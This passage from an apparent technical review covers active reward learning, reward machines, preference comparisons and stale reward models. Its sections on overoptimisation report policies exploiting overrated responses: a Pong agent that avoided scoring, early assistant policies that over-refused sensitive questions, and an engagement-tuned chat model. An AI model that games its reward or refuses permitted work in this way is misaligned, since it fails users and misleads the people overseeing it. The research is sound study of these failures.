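| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, which learns from one environment by adversarial training | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, which learns one policy from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

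The losses are multiplied by 100. IRL in a single environment did worse than plain copying on both the arbitrary and the uniform lists, even though people usually learn a reward so that it will transfer to new environments. On the arbitrary lists, round-robin IRL with ten environments did only slightly better than copying from one. Choosing environments actively from the start gave a loss 36% lower than round-robin's on the arbitrary lists, but only 9% lower on the uniform lists, where active choice picked the environments about equally often anyway.

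Active choice saved the most demonstrations in mazes on a 7 by 7 grid, with three goals of unknown value and 100 mazes to choose from. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. About a third of the mazes were like this. With no goal to reach, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. Blocking the corridor also reveals something about the part that remains open.

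The theory doesn't explain why skipping the warm-up worked so well. On the arbitrary lists, a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds raised the final loss by about 15%, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. Yet the proof needs a very long warm-up. With the experiments' settings (η = 20, runs of 100 steps and one demonstration per round), the proof's condition requires more than ten million demonstrations, even with the most favourable values for everything else. The experiments stopped at 100 demonstrations, so the 1/n guarantee doesn't cover any of them, with or without a warm-up. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may start on its own with environments that fill the gaps, which would serve the same purpose as the warm-up, but they haven't proved this.

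They also tried choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations. This worked fairly well on the random environments but did worse than round-robin in the mazes, so in the mazes, at least, the choice had to take account of what the expert had already shown. All the experts were simulated and followed the assumed choice rule exactly, so the results don't show how well the method works with people.

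### Reward machines from behaviour alone

If the reward depends on history, the learner also has to infer the expert's memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, assume that the learner knows which events occurred and how the expert acts after every sequence of events up to some length, called the depth. A SAT solver finds the smallest reward machine that assigns different states to any two sequences after which the expert acts differently on the same square. Ordinary IRL then infers the rewards.

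This method can distinguish the coffee rules without access to rewards. Under rule A (only visits with fresh coffee earn 1), an expert that has just delivered coffee heads back to the coffee machine, as it did at the start. Under rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1), the expert steps back into the office.

Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of |S|u² is always enough, where |S| is the number of squares and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof cuts loops out of long sequences, much as Corazza and colleagues did for counterexamples. In a task of patrolling four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice a depth of 6 was enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its states.

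Even at full depth, the result may differ from the true machine. In one block-stacking task, the agent earns 1 on every step after it completes the stacks in the right order. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing more. After either outcome, its actions make no difference to its reward, so the expert acts at random. The true machine has four states, but the algorithm found one with three that explained the behaviour equally well, because the expert's behaviour after success and failure can be explained without separate states. This is the ambiguity about constants again, since a reward of 1 forever and a reward of 0 forever differ only by a constant.

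Real demonstrations give only estimates of how the expert acts, so some pairs will seem to differ by chance. In a robot arm task with a million recorded runs, between 1% and 2% of the pairs were wrong, and no machine could satisfy them all. Shehab and colleagues switched to a solver that satisfies as many as possible and got the same two candidate machines as when they removed the wrong pairs by hand. They also applied the method to 200 recorded runs of thirsty mice in a maze and found a two-state machine consistent with mice that look for water first and then explore or go home. But they had allowed at most two states, so the result doesn't show that two are enough.

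### Asking how the expert would continue

Without event labels, as in the 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues, the learner must also work out which squares count as the same event. The number of possible sequences of squares grows exponentially with depth. The patrol task has 382,000 sequences at depth 9, and the expert's behaviour differs between the two sequences in 414 million pairs.

The active version examines all sequences only up to a modest depth and keeps the machines that still fit as candidates. It then looks for pairs of sequences, one step longer and ending on the same square, for which about half of the candidates predict that both sequences lead to the same machine state and half predict different states. The learner asks how the expert would act after each sequence. If the expert acts differently, the learner eliminates the candidates that predicted the same state. If the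 expert acts the same way, the learner eliminates none, because an expert can behave identically in two different machine states. The learner then repeats this one step deeper.

In the patrol task, the search started at depth 6 with 1,152 candidates and asked about 250 pairs at each further depth.

| | All sequences | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Sequences examined | 382,000 | 10,300 |
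| Pairs showing a difference | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both approaches found the same 36 solutions, which differ only in the names of the machine states and events. The active version had to go deeper but needed less than 3% of the sequences, and about two-thirds of those came from the exhaustive start. When it compared 200 candidates at a time, it narrowed the candidates down to the 36 in 96.6% of trials. Asking about random pairs left an average of 378 candidates at the same depth.

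These savings are in memory and computing time. The method assumes that it can look up the expert's complete policy, so each answer is exact and takes no effort to get. With a real expert, someone would have to reproduce two specific histories of up to 13 steps, on a grid where moves sometimes slip, and repeat each one enough times to compare how the expert acts afterwards.

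## Choosing which question to put to a person

In the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues' active learner asked about pairs of histories that split its candidate machines roughly in half. A learner that questions a person can use the same idea. If it chooses questions by expected information gain, it can also account for people sometimes answering wrongly and for any reason it has to think some candidates are more likely than others.

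### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the probability of a "yes" is p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p = ½ and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − E_θ[H(y | q, θ)].

Here y is the answer, and θ ranges over the reward hypotheses, weighted by how probable the learner considers each one. The first term is the entropy of the answer under the learner's current beliefs. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the right hypothesis. The difference is the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from not knowing the reward.

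Suppose the office robot considers rule A (only visits with fresh coffee earn 1) and rule B (every visit after the first coffee earns 1) equally likely. The robot can ask a person whether the last event of a trace earns a reward.

| Question | Entropy now | Entropy if the rule were known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does co earn a reward? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does coo earn a reward? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
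| Does coo earn a reward? (10% of answers are wrong) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the last row, almost half the information is lost even though only one answer in ten is wrong. An answer of "no" raises the odds in favour of rule A from 1:1 to 9:1. Asking again then has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, if the person's mistakes are independent.

The second term also steers the learner away from questions with random answers. Suppose the robot shows a person two identical deliveries and asks which is better. Nobody can predict the choice, so the first term is 1 bit. But the choice would be just as random if the robot knew the rule, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is 0.

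When the reward model is a neural network, the learner cannot list every hypothesis. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* instead estimates the information gained from a question by using a sample of reward models that fit the answers so far. It takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. Sampling these models is difficult because a full description of the uncertainty needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters, so the method varies the parameters only along a few directions.

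### Comparisons and disagreement

People often find it hard to score behaviour consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier to get consistent comparisons, and showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. To learn a reward from the choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers trace 1 to trace 2 with probability

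P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two traces. If the first trace earns 1 more than the second, the person picks it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however unequal the clips are.

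A comparison can provide much less information than a direct question. In the Bradley–Terry model without the random answers, a person comparing c, o, o with c, o picks each trace half the time under rule A and the longer trace 73% of the time under rule B. If the two rules are equally likely, the expected gain is only 0.04 bits. Comparing c, o, c, o with c, o, o, o is better because the totals are 2 and 1 under rule A but 2 and 3 under rule B, so the two rules rank the traces in opposite orders. The expected gain rises to 0.16 bits, still less than a third of the gain from the direct question about coo when 10% of the answers are wrong.

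Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by a simpler method, ensemble disagreement. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. This method also avoids questions with random answers, because the models don't disagree when they all predict that a person is equally likely to choose either clip. They call it a crude approximation and would ideally choose questions by how much the answers are worth to the agent.

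### Learning the reward, or only what to do

An answer can be informative about the reward and still be useless to the agent. If every run ends at the first delivery, the robot should fetch one coffee and deliver it under both rule A and rule B. Asking about coo still yields 1 bit of information about the reward, but the answer doesn't change what the robot does.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an older rule goes wrong by ignoring whether the learner already knows which action is best. In one state, the better of two actions earns either 5 or 7, with even odds, and the other earns 1. In a second state, each action independently has a 90% chance of earning 3 and a 10% chance of earning 2. The learner already knows what to do in the first state but not in the second. The older rule selects the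 state with the greatest uncertainty about how often the expert takes each action. That uncertainty is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the rule selects the first.

Bajgar and colleagues study a learner that is given the environment's dynamics and chooses the state from which a noisy expert starts the next demonstration. For each goal, they propose a separate rule for choosing that state.

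- **Reward-EIG** picks the start with the highest expected information gain about the reward itself.
- **PAC-EIG** picks the start with the highest expected information gain about mistakes in the learner's current policy. For each state and each alternative action, the learner asks whether the alternative is no better than its current choice, slightly better, or better by at least ε(1 − γ). The gain counts only what a demonstration reveals about these three categories.

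PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, given the demonstrations so far, the policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of losing less than ε compared with the best policy. To prove that PAC-EIG gets there, Bajgar and colleagues start from a learner that has no such policy yet. There must then be some state in which its choice has at least a δ/|S| chance of being seriously wrong, where |S| is the number of states. The expert would behave differently there depending on whether the learner's choice is right, so watching the expert yields at least some minimum amount of information. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so this cannot go on forever. Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries:

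4h|𝒜|²(|𝒜| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−η(1−γ)ε))²).

|𝒜| is the number of actions, η is the expert's reliability, and h is the initial uncertainty, at most ln 3 · |S||𝒜|(|𝒜| − 1). This was the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect experts, but the bound is extremely loose. For a 10 by 10 grid with four moves, η = 4, ε = δ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to about 1.5 trillion queries.

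In practice, far fewer queries were enough. On random 10 by 10 grids with two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the policy visits often met the 0.1 targets within 50 queries, and its policies did as well as the best ones. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, and both did worse than the weighted version. On 8 by 8 grids where a run could start anywhere, learning the reward and learning what to do went together, and the two kinds of rule performed about equally well. An earlier rule, which places queries where the policy risks losing most, roughly matched them. The distinction between the two goals therefore matters most when the agent will see only part of its environment.

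A third environment had a "jail", a square that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random. One earlier method uses only the first term of the information gain formula, so it starts demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It started every demonstration in the jail and learned nothing useful, while both new rules found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

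### When the learner misjudges what it knows

Expected information gain depends on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the robot is wrongly 99% sure of rule A, it calculates an expected gain of only 0.08 bits from the question about coo and may ask other questions instead.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in AVRIL, an existing method that approximates the probabilities of different rewards to save computing time. They tested it on 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations. AVRIL's 90% intervals should have contained the true reward in 90% of states, but did so in only 52%. Their own method, QVIRL, reached 90%. It estimates the value of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and derives the rewards from these values.

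The researchers then let each method choose up to 30 starting states by Reward-EIG. QVIRL nearly matched a slow reference method that samples from the true probabilities. AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries, apparently because its uncertainty estimates changed too little to help it identify informative questions. Random starts might have helped AVRIL, but the grid comparison didn't include them. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, QVIRL also did much better with active choice than with random starts.

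Errors in a model of the person's surroundings can also mislead the learner. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots such as exoskeletons. The robot cannot predict how a control setting will affect a particular wearer's body, so the wearer has to try each new setting and then say whether it was better than the previous one. The robot has to learn both what each setting does and which outcomes the wearer values.

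Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing the next setting, using simulated wearers who cared about eight kinds of outcome. To reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, random choice needed 958 trials, choosing by expected information gain (also called mutual information) needed 563, and their own method needed 413. Their method calculates how each possible result would change both of the robot's models, then picks the trial expected to settle the most among settings whose ranking is still in doubt.

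Every method needed more trials when answers were noisier, but the two active methods also saved a larger percentage of trials. Park and Collins attribute the larger savings to the second term of the formula, which separates noise from uncertainty that more data can reduce. Noise is therefore a reason to choose questions more carefully, as long as the learner has a reasonable model of the noise.

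With the largest number of outcomes tested, choosing questions by plain information gain took more trials than choosing them at random. Park and Collins suggest that it favored regions with hardly any data, where the possible rewards differ only because they extrapolate differently. Their own method kept its advantage. Leaving out an outcome that wearers cared about did far more harm than including an irrelevant one, because no choice of questions can teach the learner a reward it cannot express. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

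### Learning a reward machine from comparisons

Comparisons can also replace the membership queries in L*. In REMAP, the algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues, the teacher says which of two traces has the higher output, or that they are equal. An acceptor outputs 1 for a rewarded trace and 0 for any other.

REMAP starts without these numbers, so it fills its observation table with unknowns. When the teacher calls two traces equal, REMAP gives them the same unknown. Rows can then match or differ as in L*, and REMAP runs the same checks for closedness and consistency. Finally, a constraint solver picks numbers that fit all the comparisons.

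For rule A, the teacher first says that the empty trace, c and o are equal, so all three share an unknown output x, which could be 0 or 1. Suppose the solver picks 0, which gives the hypothesis "never rewarded". The teacher returns the counterexample co with its output, 1. REMAP then compares co with the earlier traces and finds that co is better, so x must be 0. After that, comparing any trace with co gives the same information as a membership query. If the teacher prefers co to coo, rule A holds, and if they are equal, rule B does.

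Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine after at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and k the number of possible outputs. For rule A the limit is four, compared with three for L*, because REMAP may also have to learn what the outputs are. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of traces in the table, because REMAP sorts the traces. On 14 tasks in OfficeWorld and a Minecraft-like grid, REMAP always found the right machine when a program answered the equivalence queries exactly. When random tests were used instead of exact answers, the proportion of correct machines approached 100% as the number of tests increased.

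These teachers never contradicted themselves. REMAP treats every answer as certain, so if someone mistakenly calls co and coo equal once, it uses the same unknown for both traces from then on. Later answers can outweigh such a mistake in a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, but that method doesn't guarantee finding the exact rule. REMAP also still needs equivalence queries.

### Choosing labels for a fixed data set

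When the traces are already recorded and only the answers are missing, the learner chooses which traces to ask about, without acting in the environment. *OPRIDE*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), does this with a budget of ten comparisons per task.

Yang and colleagues argue that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement wastes questions on behaviour that the best policy would never show. Their method, OPRIDE, trains several reward models and then, for each one, a value function that estimates future reward. It picks the two recorded traces whose difference in value these functions disagree about most. If one function values the first trace 10 higher than the second and another values it 10 lower, their disagreement is 20. If both value it 10 higher, their disagreement is 0, even if they assign different values to the individual traces.

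On seven simulated robot arm tasks, the final policies averaged 58 with random questions, 57 with ensemble disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. The rest of the training was the same. The gap was largest in a peg insertion task, where the scores were 14, 10 and 79. But a good score doesn't always show that the questions were good. In a pushing task, a policy trained with a reward of 0 everywhere scored 57.5, and OPRIDE scored only 59.1. Offline learning methods tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which can be decent whatever the rewards.

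In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) ask for numerical rewards instead of comparisons. They show that the loss from acting on the learned policy is at most the sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded data, and labels can't reduce it. The other is the uncertainty about rewards in the states the best policy would visit. Nobody knows those states in advance, so their method, SURE, requests labels for uncertain states from which the agent could reach states that currently look valuable. With few labels, it performed nearly as well as full labelling. OPRIDE's error bound splits in much the same way.

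The first term matters for the coffee robot, because labels cannot make up for the double visit missing from its log.

For language models, obtaining the traces can take more resources than any other step. In a typical training round, the model writes several responses to every prompt before any are compared. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DOTA, which selects prompts before the model writes responses to most of them. It favours prompts whose comparisons should change the model most, on the assumption that a large change means the model hasn't yet learned that preference. DOTA reduced computation by a factor of three on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without making them worse on 13 tasks. Because a reward model supplied the preferences, DOTA saved computing time rather than human effort.

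### Whether random questions do just as well

Elaborate methods for choosing questions may be unnecessary, because choosing at random takes almost no computation and often works. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing ensemble disagreement with random choice, in robotics tasks with 700 comparisons and in Atari games with 5,500. They report that selecting by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. The random questions continued throughout training, so they concerned the agent's latest behaviour. Performance was poor when the questions stopped early. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, so the test doesn't show how the two methods compare when people make mistakes.

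Choosing questions carefully helps most when informative questions are rare and the learner can recognise them. In the coffee example, random choice can be good enough. If the robot makes up traces of ten events by tossing a coin for each event, the last event distinguishes rule A from rule B in about a quarter of the traces, so random choice needs about four questions where careful choice needs one. If the robot instead takes traces from a log of flawless deliveries, none of them will help. In the password example, where only one sequence of 20 events earns the reward, careful choice has no advantage because every untried sequence is equally promising.

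In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues argue that informative questions aren't rare for modern language models. They studied online direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between its own latest responses without a separate reward model. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, and it made each round take about 20 times as long. They suggest that the current model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it well.

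They tested only one selection rule, though, and it is an odd choice for gaining information. It first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable. Among the responses to those prompts, it keeps the pairs whose implied rewards differ most. The model already has a clear preference in these pairs, and an answer that the learner can predict with 95% confidence carries at most 0.29 bits of information. The result therefore counts against this rule more than against active choice in general. When Gemma-2B, the smallest Google model in the study, trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its general abilities collapsed in some runs. Active selection did prevent this, but it didn't meaningfully increase how often judges preferred the model's responses. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the judges were other AI models.

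In other work on language models, active selection has reduced the number of labels needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes two examples from 2024. BAL-PM, which combines ensemble disagreement with a preference for varied prompts, needed 33–68% fewer labels. ADPO requests a comparison only when its estimate of the difference in reward is poor, and it matched ordinary preference optimisation with half as many queries. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used its reward models to pick the best of eight responses. Its method for selecting queries beat the alternatives, with the widest margin over selective sampling, which is also an active method. The result of comparing active with random selection therefore depends heavily on which active method is tested.

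Whether careful selection is worthwhile also depends on how much time and money each answer takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. When answers are that cheap, a selection method that multiplies the computing time can easily cost more than it saves. Park and Collins allow two minutes for each exoskeleton trial, so their method, which needed 545 fewer trials than random choice, would save a wearer about 18 hours.

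## Stale reward models

Even when a learner chooses its questions well, the answers are about behaviour from before it could use them. Training on the answers then changes that behaviour, and the environment and people's wishes may change too. A reward model is stale when an agent still relies on it after any of these has changed in ways its data doesn't cover.

Suppose the office robot uses the reward model learned from a log of flawless deliveries, which gives 1 for every office visit. It can go stale in three ways:

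- **The policy moves.** A robot that trains on this model stops fetching coffee, and the log has no visits without coffee to correct it.
- **The conditions change.** A second office opens on the same floor, and the log has no deliveries to it.
- **People's wants change.** The staff switch to tea, so a coffee delivery that used to earn 1 now earns 0.

The old data are still correct when the policy or conditions change, but they leave out what now matters. If what people want changes, some of the old data become wrong, and training on them does harm.

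A model can also be wrong from the start, so that it mispredicts rewards for new samples even when the behaviour, the conditions and what people want are the same as in training. This happens when there are too few data, when raters favour long answers that are no better, or when the learner cannot represent the true reward. The robot's model never matched the true rule either, but its error made no difference as long as the robot always brought coffee. More data of the same kind can help a model that had too few examples, but correcting the robot's model requires data from visits without coffee.

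### How a frozen reward model fails

Most research on staleness concerns the moving policy, because ordinary training moves the policy every time. In the usual procedure for language models, people compare responses from an initial policy π₁, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then freeze the reward model and train a new policy to score well on it. The trouble builds up in steps:

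1. People mostly compare responses that π₁ produces often, so the reward model is most accurate for those. For rare responses it has to extrapolate, and it scores some too high and others too low.
2. Training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Some score high because they are good, and others because the model overrates them. The score doesn't show which is which.
3. Underrated responses become rarer, so those errors matter less. Overrated responses become more common, so those errors matter more.
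4. The policy now produces many responses that were rare or absent in the data. No new comparisons correct the frozen model, so training continues in the same direction.

A small calculation shows how suddenly this can go wrong. Suppose π₁ produces three kinds of response:

| Response | Frequency under π₁ | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.99% | 1 | 1 |
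| Odd | 0.01% | −1 | 3 |

Most methods subtract from the average score a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₁. The policy with the best average score after this penalty produces response a with probability proportional to π₁(a)e^(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the response's score. With a smaller β, this policy favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

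| β | Share of odd responses | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 2.40 | −0.48 |

The average score keeps rising as β falls, but the true reward rises only at first and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the primary risk of learning rewards from preferences. Ten thousand comparisons of π₁'s responses would include about two odd ones, so the labellers had almost no chance to prevent it.

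### Pong and the weekly refresh

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested asking all the questions at the beginning of training, a version they called "no online queries". In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses most of its points, so early clips show many points lost and few won. Normally, they kept asking questions throughout training, but the rate fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled.

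Five years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in a language model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model not used in training gave the policy lower scores than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

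Some early policies pushed the harmlessness score to the upper edge of the range in the data. They gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The raters had been picking the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply would look like.

Bai and colleagues refreshed their data by giving raters new policies to talk to roughly once a week for about five weeks. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. They also kept several policies in use at once, because training tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

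To check that the weekly refresh helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on data sets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model. The other was an even mixture of three sources: the original model, the original model with a reward model used to select its best response (usually out of 16), and the refreshed policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because a third of the mixture came from responses selected with the reward model. Bai and colleagues also note that the quality of their raters probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been better.

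Their final reward model, trained on all three sources, agreed with raters on 74% of new comparisons from the original model but only 67% of those from the refreshed policies. Good responses are harder to rank than mediocre ones, so lower accuracy on later data is not enough to show that a reward model is stale.

The project also gives a hint that what raters want can change. Raters found smaller differences between models than in an earlier study. Bai and colleagues say the main difference was a change in how they sampled responses, but add that the raters' expectations may have changed, since most had recently been talking to better models.

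### The coverage argument for fresh data

A data set covers a policy well if it contains plenty of examples of what the policy does. Researchers measure this with a coverage coefficient. A simple version divides each response's frequency under the new policy by its frequency in the data and takes the largest ratio. In the example with β = 0.25, the odd response has a frequency of 72% under the new policy and 0.01% in the data, a ratio of about 7,200.

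Only about one in 5,000 comparisons between two responses from π₁ pairs an odd response with another kind. For two responses from the new policy, the share is about 40%. A hundred new comparisons therefore test the overrated response about as often as 200,000 old ones.

The correction improves the policy's behaviour. With the frozen scores, the average true reward is at most about 0.45 for any β. If new comparisons lowered the odd response's score to −1, the policy with β = 0.25 would average 0.86.

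*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that any learner that samples only from the original policy must use more comparisons when that policy covers the target poorly. If each batch instead comes from the latest policy and is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and the next error is smaller. The argument requires no deliberate exploration, which is consistent with Kang's result for greedy methods.

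Coverage also explains when a fixed data set is enough. With β = 1, the ratio for the odd response is only about 17, and the average score exceeds the true reward by less than 0.01. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for learning from fixed comparisons that depend on coverage in this way. A developer who needs only a modest improvement can keep the policy close to the data and never refresh the data.

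### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new comparisons takes time and money. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to correct the reward model using the old comparisons.

They first show why even unlimited old data may not be enough. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit is a compromise that suits the responses in the data. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to one stretch of a curve, more points from that stretch make the line more precise there but don't make it follow the next stretch.

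Their method gives each comparison between responses a and b the weight

w = π(a)π(b) / (π₁(a)π₁(b)),

where π is the current policy. A pair that the current policy would produce more often than π₁ therefore counts for more. They retrain the reward model with these weights, train the policy further, and repeat. In each round, the penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of π₁.

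The probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer a to b appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the full formula, so they cancel. The method therefore assumes that the distribution of prompts and people's preferences have stayed the same, and it can correct only for changes in the policy.

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method's summaries beat reference summaries 74% of the time after three rounds, compared with 63% for standard training. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries. Much of the gain came from the new penalty. In a separate set of single runs, the win rate was 59.6% for standard training, 67.5% for standard training with the new penalty, and 71.7% for the full method.

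It is also unclear how much the weights contributed. Very uneven weights let a few comparisons dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. Ratios for whole responses can be much larger than a million, so the weights still differed, but far less than the theory requires.

Reweighting also can't supply missing evidence. It can't help if the log contains no odd responses, and if there are only two among 20,000, the method has to rely heavily on those two examples and their labels.

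### Updating policy and reward model in turn

Another way to avoid asking people is to guess their answers. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against the reward model and then collect two responses to each prompt, one from before this training and one from after. They assume the later response is better and train the reward model on these pairs, along with some earlier data. They then train the policy against the updated reward model.

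On AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with reference responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 54.1% of the comparisons after adjustment for length. Three rounds of training against a fixed reward model gave 47.2%.

The assumption behind the labels is risky because it holds only if the last round of training improved the policy. In the example with β = 0.25, training replaces good responses with odd ones, so the method would train the reward model to score odd responses higher, which strengthens the original mistake. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the old reward model gives the earlier response a clearly higher score, but this filter can't catch a response that the old model scores too highly. They acknowledge that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue indefinitely.

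In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's average accuracy on a standard test rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of reasoning questions, where it rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. They suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning and so supplied good training pairs. The updated reward model was also better at training a different language model, so what it had learned was not specific to one policy.

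*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a compromise in which only part of the data has human feedback. Each training step updates an evaluator on that part and then uses the evaluator to score the rest.

### Staleness in a production system

Meta's experience with a social chat product shows how quickly a reward model can lose its accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much, which isn't necessarily good for them. After releasing a version, the team collected new comparisons and retrained the reward models.

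The table shows how often reward models agreed with raters who were chatting with the characters. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Latest training data | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

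The September model did no better than guessing on a batch from less than a month later. When raters judged recorded conversations instead, it scored 72.5% on its latest batch and 56–58% on later ones.

Nie and colleagues suggest that the live conversations had changed more or were harder to judge. Difficulty alone can't explain the low scores, because models with newer data did much better on the same batches. But noisy labels lower all the scores. In a separate test, a reward model without the new training matched 59% of labels from single raters, but 67% of labels that three raters agreed on.

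Several things changed between batches, including the chat model, the users' conversations and, from version 9 on, the product, which could now generate images. A change in what raters wanted is a less likely cause, because the team kept its instructions to raters nearly constant. Adding new comparisons also didn't reduce accuracy on old batches, as it probably would have if the new labels had contradicted the old ones.

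Regular retraining didn't prevent overoptimisation within a single version. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%, which limits how far the policy can move before the next batch of comparisons.

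The team also trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

### How much fresh data help

The largest measured savings come from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on comparisons collected in four ways:

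- *Offline:* all responses came from the initial model.
- *Periodic:* they retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons.
- *Online:* they updated both after every 64 comparisons.
- *Online with chosen questions:* they also picked, from 16 responses to each prompt, the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most.

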